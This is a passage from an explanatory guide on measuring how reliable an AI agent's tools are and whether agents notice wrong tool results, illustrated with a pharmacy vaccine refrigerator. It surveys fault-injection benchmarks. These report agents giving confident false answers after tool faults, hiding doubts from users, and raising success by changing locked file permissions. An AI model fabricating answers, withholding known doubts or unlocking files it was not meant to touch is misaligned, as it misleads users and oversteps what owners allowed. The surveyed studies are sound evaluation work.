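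Recording a tool's version is necessary but may not be enough. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same queries to 59 tools on published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools began to give different responses even though their version numbers hadn't changed. A changed response is a good reason to measure the error rate again, although it isn't necessarily wrong.

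Chen and colleagues propose storing a tool's responses to a set of test queries while the tool is trusted, then later sending it a random selection of those queries and comparing the answers. If the stored responses were wrong, the tool will pass by repeating them. In one of their experiments, two altered tools also passed every time because none of the stored queries tested the part that had changed.

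An agent also stops learning about a source that it stops using or checking. If it no longer asks for hand counts because the database has done well for months, nobody will notice when the database gets worse, just as nobody will notice when a bad search tool it has stopped using improves. Samani and Atkeson recommend still sending some queries to every source the agent might use, and still checking a random sample of answers even when errors are rare.

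Those checks can be more frequent for some kinds of query than for others. A pharmacist with little time will want to check doubtful answers more often. This distorts the raw error rate, but propensity weighting can correct for it. The propensity is the probability that she checks a given answer, and each checked answer is weighted by one divided by that probability.

Suppose the database gives 900 answers about untouched stock and 100 about stock that someone has moved. The pharmacist checks a random tenth of the answers about untouched stock and a random half of those about moved stock.

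| | Answers | Checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched stock | 900 | 90 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Moved stock | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 11 | | 30 |

The raw rate is 11 errors in 140 checks, or 7.9%. The weighted estimate is 30 errors in 1,000 answers, or 3%. The raw rate is too high because moved stock makes up a third of the checks but only a tenth of the answers.

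Large weights make the estimate unstable. One more error among the 90 checks of untouched stock would raise the estimate from 3% to 4%. The method also requires the pharmacist to know the probabilities, none of which can be zero. If she never checks untouched stock, weighting can't make up for the missing evidence.

### Calibrating instruments

Calibration is the standard procedure for physical instruments. CF Metrologie's *What is a calibration?* quotes the official definition, which has two steps. Someone compares the instrument's readings with reference values, then uses the comparison to correct later readings. If probe A shows 8.6 °C in a bath at 8.0 °C, the agent should subtract 0.6 °C from readings near 8 °C. None of the 40 loggers that Chojnacky and colleagues tested let users adjust the display, so the software that reads the logger would have to apply the correction.

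A pharmacy can check its temperature probes against a mixture of ice and pure water, which stays at 0 °C. Chojnacky and colleagues packed an insulated flask with ice and distilled water and left the probes in it for at least three hours. They consider this check good enough for a probe that only monitors a refrigerator. Excluding the model with the large fluid vial, only 2 of 100 comparisons at 5 °C were outside the stated accuracy. For a probe that monitors a freezer or a warm room, they recommend comparisons at several temperatures.

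Drift can make a calibration out of date. JCGM restricts the term *instrumental drift* to changes in the instrument itself, so a refrigerator that slowly warms up is not an example. Chojnacky and colleagues found no appreciable drift after battery changes, car journeys, cross-country shipping, 13 months in storage or seven months of daily use. NIST (2012) also found none over 19 months, although one logger read 0.5 °C too high in all three ice-bath tests, exceeding its stated accuracy of 0.3 °C. Going by these studies, the imaginary probe C, whose error grew by 0.8 °C in five months, would be an unusually poor instrument.

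Drift also casts doubt on past readings. If a probe passes its test in January and fails in June, nobody knows when it went wrong, and the agent has to reconsider every conclusion that relied on the probe's readings between the two tests. A monthly ice-bath check would cut the doubtful period from five months to one.

Even with a calibrated instrument, some doubt remains about the true value, which JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) calls measurement uncertainty. To estimate it, engineers list the separate contributions. For their test chamber, Chojnacky and colleagues attributed 0.03 °C to uneven temperature, 0.03 °C to the logger's display resolution, 0.02 °C to scatter in the logger's readings, and 0.01 °C each to the reference thermometer and scatter in its readings. Independent contributions are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their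 squares, which here gives about 0.05 °C. Doubling that gives ±0.10 °C, a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

JCGM warns that leaving out an important contribution to uncertainty can lead to wrong decisions about whether a value is within a limit. Suppose the agent's software includes the 0.05 °C of uncertainty from calibration but leaves out the 0.3 °C from the distance between the probe and the vaccine. The real range is then about ±0.6 °C instead of ±0.1 °C. At a reading of 7.7 °C, the agent would conclude that the vaccine is below 8 °C, when it could be at 8.3 °C.

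Uncertainty in a test also affects the error rate it measures. For a logger with a stated accuracy of ±0.25 °C, Chojnacky and colleagues put the chance of wrongly passing it at 3.3% and of wrongly failing it at 4.5%. For ±0.5 °C, both chances are about 2%. If such a test finds that 4% of loggers fail, a good part of those failures may be errors in the test.

### When there is no ground truth

Sometimes an answer can only be checked after the agent needs it. For example, a pharmacy's monthly stock count may show which of the database's earlier answers were wrong. The pharmacist can then score those answers, provided the agent stored them unchanged. If checking every answer is possible but impractical, checking even 30 at random is useful. If all 30 are correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 10%.

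Another option is to ask the source questions with known answers, as with the ice bath or the stored queries of Chen and colleagues. The measured error rate applies to other questions only so far as they resemble the test questions. A simulator can also supply the reference answers, but Samani and Atkeson recommend first measuring its errors against real outcomes. Fault injection, which a later section covers, tests how the agent responds to a wrong answer rather than how often the source is wrong.

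Consistency checks can find errors without an outside reference. For example, yesterday's stock plus deliveries minus doses used should equal today's stock. If the figures don't balance on 3% of days, at least one of them was wrong on each of those days. Figures that always balance may still be wrong, such as when someone forgot to enter both a delivery and the doses taken from it.

Two sources can agree more often than either is right. Suppose two language models answer 100 questions. Both are right on 85, both give the same wrong answer on 9, and they differ on 6. They agree 94% of the time, but neither can be right on more than 91 questions. At least one model is wrong on each of the 6 questions where they differ, so their error rates must average at least 3%.

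Samani and Atkeson conclude that estimates based on agreement between language models overstate the models' reliability, because models that share training data or context can make similar errors. In a molecule-design study they cite, every model underestimated the same property, so giving some models more weight than others could not remove the error.

Other studies suggest that shared errors are common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions probably raise this figure, because one wrong option is often more attractive than the rest. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Using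 better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

If the only evidence for a source is that it agrees with other sources, disagreements give a lower limit on its error rate, but how much higher the rate might be is effectively unknown. The vaccine agent should not destroy the stock based on such a source alone.

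## Testing whether an agent notices a wrong tool result

The formula for errors over a long task requires a detection rate as well as an error rate, and measuring detection from real errors is slow. If the stock database is wrong 4% of the time, 1,000 answers contain only about 40 errors, and testers have to find them before checking whether the agent noticed. Testers therefore corrupt results on purpose and watch what the agent does with them. Engineers had already used this method, called fault injection, on conventional computer systems for decades.

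In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested whether language models notice a broken calculator's mistakes. They showed five models 600 arithmetic answers, half of them wrong, and asked the models to accept or reject each one. Without any warning that the calculator might fail, GPT-4 judged 92% of the answers correctly and GPT-3.5 79%. How often the models rejected a wrong answer depended more on how many characters had changed than on how large the error was. An agent that judges readings this way could easily miss an emergency if a sensor reported 5.6 °C instead of 8.6 °C, because only one digit is wrong.

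In normal use, nobody asks an agent to judge each result, so it has to notice an error in the middle of a job. Testing that takes a more elaborate procedure. In the pharmacy, the tester would choose a point in the task, such as the agent's third reading of probe A. The refrigerator is at 8.6 °C, but software between the agent and the probe changes the reply to 5.1 °C. The tester must not change the refrigerator's temperature, because cooling it to 5.1 °C would make the reading true. Later readings are correct, so the agent can discover the error by reading the probe again. The tester also runs the same task without the false reading, as a baseline.

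The tester then scores separately whether the agent treated the reading as suspect, whether it changed course (for example by reading probe B), and whether the task still ended as it should. A single success score would not distinguish an agent that never doubted the reading from one that doubted it but didn't know what to do next.

### How often agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, applied this procedure to 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated systems such as a file store, a trading account and a travel-booking service. The study ran 1,920 trials across six models. In most trials, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each produced an error message. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%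 or a list with one item missing.

Another language model then read the tool result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This model was not told whether there was a fault.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
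| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Together, the agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit failures and 58.8% of the silent ones. But they reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of the agents that objected to a wrong value would have objected to the right one too. If 26.8% would have objected whatever the result was, the wrong value prompted an objection in about 44% of the remaining cases (32 of 73.2 percentage points). The same correction gives 88% for explicit failures.

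If an agent detects 44% of errors and 2% of results are wrong, the formula gives a 20% chance of at least one unnoticed error in 20 results, and a 68% chance in 100. False alarms are also a problem, as they were with probe A. If all the errors are plausible, the agent would object to about 27% of all results, and only about 4% of its objections would concern a wrong one.

The right-hand column of the table needs a baseline for a different reason. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can do the same task differently each time. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a plausible wrong value matched a fault-free run about 3 percentage points less often than that, which is within ordinary variation. Without the baseline, the wrong value would seem to have spoiled about 40% of the runs. Only the missing tool clearly changed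 how the tasks ended.

The wrong values can still do harm. Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated systems, which does not change when an agent only repeats a wrong value to the user. If the pharmacist asks for the current temperature and the agent wrongly answers "5.1 °C", the refrigerator ends up in the same state as after a correct answer.

The study also gives only weak evidence that noticing a fault helps an agent recover. Agents that noticed recovered in 55.6% of trials and the others in 55.7%, but this comparison mixes faults of very different kinds. Among trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high for agents that noticed. After adjusting for the model as well, the ratio fell to about 1.3, which could be due to chance. Since each fault occurred only once, an agent could recover by luck if it called the tool again for some other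 reason.

### False answers after a fault

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* scored the agents' final answers instead. Its testbed, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools that work on real files and databases and a local web server. The researchers wrote 30 tasks with known answers and used nine kinds of tool fault. Every task had a way around the fault. Some faults were permanent, and others were temporary, so that a second attempt succeeded half the time. Four agents made 2,100 runs with a fault.

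The share of correct answers ranged from 18.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Depending on the model, between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident false answer. The remaining runs ended in an honest failure, which here includes giving no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9%), but it gave a false answer more than three times as often (19.0% against 5.5%), a difference a builder would miss by comparing only correct answers.

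The kind of fault also made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Confident false answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750.

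The 38.3% probably understates how often partial data leads to false answers. In about 100 of the 324 runs behind that figure, the fault either never occurred or changed nothing, for example because the tool had returned only one row. If none of those runs ended in a false answer, the rate among the others was about 56%. But the researchers report outcomes only for runs with a fault, so the agents might have given some of the false answers anyway.

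The rate of honest failure after "permission denied" is high partly because the test prevented agents from changing a file's permissions. Without this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Whether this counts as recovery in real use depends on why the file was locked, since unlocking a file that its owner meant to protect is worse than failing the task.

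The researchers conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the kind of fault than on the model, but the evidence for this is thin. The kind of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in false answers and the model explained 3.8%, which leaves about nine-tenths that neither explained on its own.

Another benchmark shows much larger differences between models. In *PlanBench-XL*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 327 retail tasks and a searchable collection of 1,665 tools, then replaced some of the tools the agents needed. In 80.6% of its failures under these conditions, GPT-5.4 reported that it could not find the answer. Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong value in 71.7% of its failures, and Gemini-3.5-Flash kept searching until the run ended in 85.1% of its failures. Each model's failures followed a similar pattern with the original tools.

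### Whether agents accept bad data at first sight

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* argues that an agent gives false answers because it accepts bad data the first time it sees them and builds its answer on them, which the paper calls "silent ingestion". It argues against the explanation that the agent keeps retrying, runs out of attempts and then makes something up.

The retry figures seem to support the account. When faults were permanent, agents that retried a failing call at most once gave a false answer in 20.7% of runs. Agents that retried three or more times gave a false answer in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%.

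But these figures count only retries after a visible failure, and partial data never cause a visible failure. All the runs with partial data are therefore in the low-retry group, which raises its rate of false answers whether or not retrying has any effect. When access was denied outright, false answers stayed between 11% and 15% regardless of the number of retries. So the retry figures are good evidence against the idea that retrying leads agents to make up answers, but they don't show that retrying makes an agent honest.

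The researchers also counted how often agents repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data. Agents repeated it at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a false answer. This fits the account but is a weak test of it. The faults were permanent, so a repeated call would have returned bad data again. An agent that distrusted the data would have done better to try another tool. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

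A better test kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same and changed only the tool's reply. Agents gave a false answer in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data were unavailable. The lack of an error message cannot fully explain the higher rate after partial data, because the empty result had no error message either. Agents went wrong most often when the reply contained something they could use. The difference between partial data and the message was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% and 33%), which often invented answers even when it had no data.

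Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, provide evidence that separates noticing a fault from finding a way round it. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. The researchers decided in advance which tool would fail and what it would return, so all nine models faced the same faults. They counted a recovery when the agent retried successfully, found another route, or stopped because no route existed. Average recovery rates, after a prompt warning that tools might fail, were roughly:

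| | Error message | Wrong value without an error message |
|---|---|---|
| Fault on the first call only | 81% | 28% |
| Fault on every call | 38% | 18% |

In the top row, the remedy in both columns is to call the tool again. The agents did so more than 50 percentage points more often after an error message, most likely because they did not realise anything was wrong without one.

The wrong values in this benchmark were often implausible. They included results that were physically impossible, internally inconsistent or missing required fields. A simple program could have caught many of them, for instance by rejecting a negative stock count.

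Liu and colleagues measured how often agents pass a wrong value on to a later tool. When a replacement tool returned a wrong value without an error, such as a refund status of "tuna", the agents passed it on in 42.2% of cases. The share was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. The agents never passed on an error message.

### Noticing a fault and knowing what to do

If agents fail mainly because they don't recognise a fault, telling them about it should help a lot. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Function Calling* with ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks in which the tools are faulty but the agent can still reach the right answer. A tool might return its value in a new format or drop part of the agent's request, or two tools might return conflicting results. The best of twelve models solved 51.3% of the tasks.

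The agents could usually deal with a fault once they knew what it was. On a sample of 200 tasks, the researchers let five models try again after a failure. Ten more rounds of interaction raised the share of solved tasks by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A short description of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points, which made up for 60 to 80% of the drop the faults had caused. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0% with the description and 52.0% with the extra rounds.

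These gains are larger than we could expect from a real agent. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could step in exactly when an agent had failed. They also knew what was wrong because they had caused it. In the pharmacy, someone who knew that probe A was faulty would replace it.

The same study shows that an agent's first reaction to an error is a poor guide to the agent's quality. After the first failed call, every model, from the best to much weaker ones, most often tried the same tool again, in 44 to 76% of cases. Retrying works for a timeout but is useless if the tool's units have changed.

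Noticing a fault does not always enable an agent to complete its task. Liu and colleagues blocked some tools but always left at least one working route to the answer, sometimes only the longest. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when no tools were blocked, about 30% when one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest. When an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep looking, up to five times. This raised most models' success rates by less than 5 percentage points. Agents in this benchmark had to search for each tool, so even one that recognised a broken tool could fail to find another that worked.

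### Deliberation

Two of the studies seem to conflict on whether deliberation helps. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which deliberate at length before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. There was no clear difference in recovery. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that confident false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents were not allowed to write out any reasoning before each action.

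The two studies compared different amounts of reasoning. Kraishan told every model to work step by step, so even the ordinary models could reason in their messages. He therefore compared some reasoning with more reasoning, and the paired models may also differ in their training. The other study compared the same agents with and without written reasoning. A little reasoning may therefore help an agent catch bad data, and a lot more may add nothing.

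The two studies also measured different outcomes. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent's message treated it as a problem. If reasoning models leave more of their doubts out of their messages, they would score lower even if they noticed just as many faults. The other study graded final answers. Without reasoning, the share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% and 45.5%), but the agents gave more false answers and fewer honest reports of failure.

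The evidence that reasoning models notice fewer wrong tool results is also uneven. The drop was clearest for Qwen, at 16.6 points. DeepSeek's drop of 4.0 points could be chance, and Claude's, at 6.2 points, depended on the method of analysis. In Tian and colleagues' benchmark, a Qwen model solved 41.9% of the tasks with thinking mode on and 37.2% with it off. These results don't justify choosing a reasoning model on the assumption that it will check its tools more carefully, but they are also too little to rule one out.

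### Warnings in the prompt

Kraishan tested a simple remedy by instructing two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they had expected. The instruction made no measurable difference. The models noticed 60.6% of silent failures without it and 59.6% with it.

Other warnings have worked better. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 solve arithmetic problems step by step with the broken calculator, a one-sentence warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%. But the model had only one result to check and could redo the calculation. When the task was only to accept or reject answers, warnings also led the smaller models to reject many correct ones.

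In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues used a longer warning to instruct agents to check that fields were present and values reasonable, and to stop and report if no tool could do a required step. For silent faults that affected only the first call, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve. Even with the warning, Gemini remained far below the roughly 70% it achieved without faults.

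Two differences may explain why this warning worked and Kraishan's did not. This warning described what a bad result looks like, and many of the bad results in ToolMaze fit that description, whereas a number that is 30% too high does not. Kraishan's agents also already had an instruction to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so the extra sentence added less new information.

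Telling an agent to be honest has a similar limit. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values reduced false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%. It worked best when the tool had returned an error. After "permission denied", for example, false answers fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data, they went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats partial data as complete has no indication that it is breaking the instruction.

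For the refrigerator, a specific warning such as "a reading that has not changed at all for two hours suggests a jammed probe" is therefore more promising than "check every reading". Having ordinary software make that check and send the agent an error message would be safer still, since agents respond to error messages much more reliably. The same paper tested a separate monitoring program, which a later section covers.

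### Grading the runs

Every figure for noticing depends on someone's reading of what the agent wrote. With thousands of runs, researchers usually leave this to another language model, so they need to know how reliable the judge is. The simplest measure is how often two judges agree. But two judges who both say "noticed" most of the time will agree often by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

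kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kraishan labelled a sample of trials by hand and compared his labels with the judge's on 92 of them. They agreed 85.9% of the time on whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The other reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 54.5%, so kappa is (0.859 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.69. He had first tried three labels, with a separate one for agents that noticed something odd and then explained it away. With those labels, kappa was only 0.47, and he dropped the distinction. The loss matters because an agent that explains away a strange temperature has a different problem from one that never notices it.

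The judge's errors could affect the comparison between explicit and silent failures. The judge was not told which trials had faults, but its input included the tool results, and an error message makes a fault obvious. If seeing an error message made the judge more likely to credit the agent with noticing the fault, the real gap is smaller than 32.5 percentage points, though it is unlikely to disappear.

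*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found the same weakness in behavioural labels. Two Claude models sorted 216 runs into categories such as "retry loop" and "drift", and chose the same category 67% of the time (kappa 0.58). They agreed 94% of the time (kappa 0.91) on a task that leaves much less to interpretation, in which they compared the final answers with the known correct ones and labelled each one correct, false or an honest failure. Since both judges were Claude models, they may still share mistakes.

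Some answers can be checked without a judge. Tian and colleagues had a program compare each final answer with the correct one, and people who reviewed 100 of its verdicts agreed with 97. This comparison is enough for a builder who mainly wants to know whether wrong tool results make an agent's answers worse. To learn why they do, someone has to read at least some of the runs.

### How far the results carry over

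The two studies with the most detailed scoring tested mostly small or old models, including Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and the strongest were Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4. Newer models may well notice more wrong results. But GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which appear in the ToolMaze and PlanBench-XL results, also did much worse when a tool gave no error message. According to Zhu and colleagues, a model with ten times as many parameters completed 17.9 percentage points more of the fault-free tasks but recovered from only 4.9 points more of the faults. These figures come from only six models, which also differed in many ways other than size.

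The tasks are artificial too. In most of them, the researchers made sure there was a way to work around the fault, which may not be true of real failures. Kraishan limited each trial to 15 tool calls, and 27% of trials reached that limit. DeepSeek-R1 also often wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the software did not run them.

Bugs in the test software can look like mistakes by the agent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reused ToolMaze and found that when a model wrote several calls in one reply, ToolMaze's software ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the record. The model then treated the other calls as if they had run. This could have lowered the scores of models that often send several calls at once, whether or not a tool fault was present.

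A builder who needs an agent's detection rate therefore has to measure it on that agent's own work, starting with the values that the dependency trace marked. Suppose the pharmacist's supplier runs the agent 100 times with a false temperature and 100 times without, and the agent objects in 59 of the runs with the false temperature and 27 of the runs without it. The difference is 32 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 19 to 45.

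That range is right only if the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same few tasks are not. If the 374 trials in Kraishan's study had been independent, the range around the 58.8% detection rate would have been about 54% to 64%. Because the trials came from only 24 tasks, the range was 46% to 71%. The supplier would therefore learn more from 100 different situations, with different probes, times of day and sizes of error, than from running ten situations ten times each.

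## Choosing between a tool result and the model's own knowledge

A language model can answer some questions without a tool, using facts it learned in training. Suppose the vaccine agent looks up the storage range for a new delivery and the search tool returns "−50 to −15 °C", but the model would have answered 2 to 8 °C without the search. Either could be wrong, because the search may have found the entry for another vaccine, or the manufacturer may have changed its guidance since the model was trained.

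The right response depends on which of four cases the agent is in:

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | Give the answer they share | Keep the model's answer |
| The model is wrong | Follow the tool | Report the conflict and give neither answer |

A tester who records only how often an agent follows the tool can't tell whether the agent chooses well. Suppose two agents each face 100 conflicts between a tool result and their own knowledge. The tool is right in 80 conflicts and the agent's own knowledge is right in the other 20, and both agents follow the tool 80 times. One follows the tool only when it is right, so it answers all 100 questions correctly. The other follows the tool in 60 of the 80 conflicts where it is right and in all 20 where it is wrong, so it answers only 60 correctly.

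### How often models keep a correct answer

In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which they knew which of the four cases applied to each question. They collected 542 short factual questions with verified answers and prepared a plausible wrong answer to each, such as a different date or person. Each model first had to give its best guess without a tool. It then received the same question with a tool result that was right, wrong or an error message.

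Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed a tool almost regardless of whether it was correct. When their own answer was wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86 to 93% of cases. When their own answer was right and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer in only 6.5 to 17.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78 to 86% of cases.

The researchers regard the 6.5 to 17.1% range as an upper bound for ordinary use. However, some of the models' correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which a model has good reason to give up. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters kept its correct answer in 21% of cases, which is still low.

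The benchmark is a poor basis for ranking models. When the instructions were reworded, the share of cases in which a model kept its correct answer changed by 7 to 15 percentage points, about as much as most of the differences between models. Two people read 120 responses to wrong tool results and found none that acknowledged the disagreement, so probably fewer than 3% of such responses do.

### Adoption and override with three tools

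Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models as agents that called the tools themselves. The researchers corrupted the results of three tools:

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results to support a wrong answer. In the main condition the answer was plausible, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. In two other conditions it was the answer to an unrelated question ("11") or an invented name ("Teslan Fengrave").
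- **Sub-agent.** The agents summarised papers and novels with the help of another model, which returned five-sentence summaries. In the main condition, the researchers replaced one of the central claims with a false one. In the other, they kept the original claims and added a false one.
- **Code executor.** The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, or between about 2 and 101 in a second condition. In half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

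The adoption rate is the share of cases in which an agent carried the corrupted content into its final answer. The override rate is the same share on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The averages in the main condition were:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
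| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A model that doesn't know the answer has good reason to believe a search result, so a high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault. The override rate is more worrying, since the model could have answered correctly on its own. An agent might reasonably distrust its memory of a fact that changes quickly, but the agents overrode correct answers in search about as often when the fact never changes (54%) as when it changes fast (56%). For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the corrupted results.

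The agents rejected many cruder errors. In search, their adoption rate fell to 36.9% for invented answers and 12.6% for unrelated ones. With the code executor, they adopted 56% of wrong values with the correct sign and 15% of those with the sign reversed.

Resisting one tool's errors did not mean a model would resist another's. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, had an override rate of 4.7% with the code executor and 59.1% with search. Four GPT models solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but adopted the tool's wrong output on 49 to 60% of those.

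In a smaller test on 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49 to 59% of the wrong answers and had override rates of 33 to 40%. These figures are rough because each model answered each question only once with the tool and once without it. The 95% range for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%.

Yang and colleagues also tried harder tasks. When agents answered multiple-choice questions about long texts from a sub-agent's report, the override rate reached 91.9%. This evidence is weaker than it seems because many of the overridden answers may have been guesses. Without the report, the models answered only 40% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options would give 25%. A test in which agents had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation is more convincing. Their accuracy was 98% with correct results and 20% when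 both search and the code executor were wrong.

### Tool results and text in the prompt

Some earlier studies put a wrong passage directly into the prompt instead of having an agent call a tool. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou published ClashEval, a benchmark that measured how often models followed such a passage when they had answered correctly without it. According to Yang and colleagues, ClashEval also examined how this rate varied with the size of the error and the model's confidence, and tested corrections based on the model's probabilities.

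Findings about how models treat wrong information in a prompt may not apply to tool results. Yang and colleagues compared how often six models adopted a wrong value from a tool and the same kind of value stated by the user. For search, the rates were similar (75% and 77%). For arithmetic, agents adopted 40.2% of the wrong values from the code executor but only 1.8% of those from the user. The two arithmetic tests also differed in whether the agent had a tool at all, so the source of the value may not explain the whole gap.

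Varlamov and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong value 35 percentage points less often when the value was presented as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result. Llama-3.1-8B followed it 11 points less often, and three other models showed no clear change. A builder therefore has to test an agent with values presented the way it will receive them.

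### Doubts that don't reach the user

An agent may suspect that a result is wrong and still pass it on. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote just before giving a wrong value as their final answer. With the code executor, two Qwen models mentioned some conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs and the correct value in 73% and 64%, but only 12 of their 528 final answers warned the user.

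The figures for conflict include remarks about rounding and formatting, so they overstate how often the models doubted the value itself. The figures for the correct value don't have this problem. The GPT models mentioned a conflict in at most 15% of runs, but their provider releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts.

Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that contained a wrong value from search or the code executor included a warning. Muse Glimmer gave most of the warnings, and without it the share was 1.5%. The pharmacist can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of a warning about whether the agent had doubts. The low rate of warnings also makes it more plausible that the reasoning models Kraishan tested had doubts they left out of their messages.

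### Prompts to compare, verify or disclose

Yang and colleagues tested three additional instructions on six of the models. The "compare" instruction was to compare the tool result with what the agent already knew. The "verify" instruction was to respond to a conflict with one new query, framed differently, to look for independent evidence against the result. The "disclose" instruction was to state any conflict in the answer and explain which claim the agent had used.

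In the table, accuracy is how often the model answered correctly when the tool was right, and adoption is how often it adopted the tool's answer when the tool was wrong.

| Tool and measure | No prompt added | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
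| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

The compare prompt reduced adoption most in search and with the sub-agent, but it also reduced accuracy when those tools were right. Nearly all the loss in search came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. This model also encountered the corrupted results on far fewer questions than before, so it had probably stopped searching on many questions.

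Whether the compare prompt is worth using depends on how often the tool is wrong. On questions where agents saw the wrong answer both with and without the prompt, it reduced adoption in search by 5.3 percentage points. It also reduced accuracy with correct results by 3.3 points. If a share e of search results is wrong, the prompt helps only when

5.3e > 3.3(1 − e),

which means that e must be above 38%. Even this assumes that every wrong answer the agent avoids becomes a right one. A builder whose search tool is wrong that often would do better to replace it.

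The verify prompt had no measurable downside. On matched questions, it reduced adoption by 4.0 points in search and with the sub-agent, and by 9.8 points with the code executor. The effect varied a lot between models. With the code executor, adoption fell by 29 points for GPT-5.4-nano and did not change for Gemma-4-31B. The prompt could help more with search in real use, because the researchers had removed the correct answer from the search results and a second search would usually return the same wrong one.

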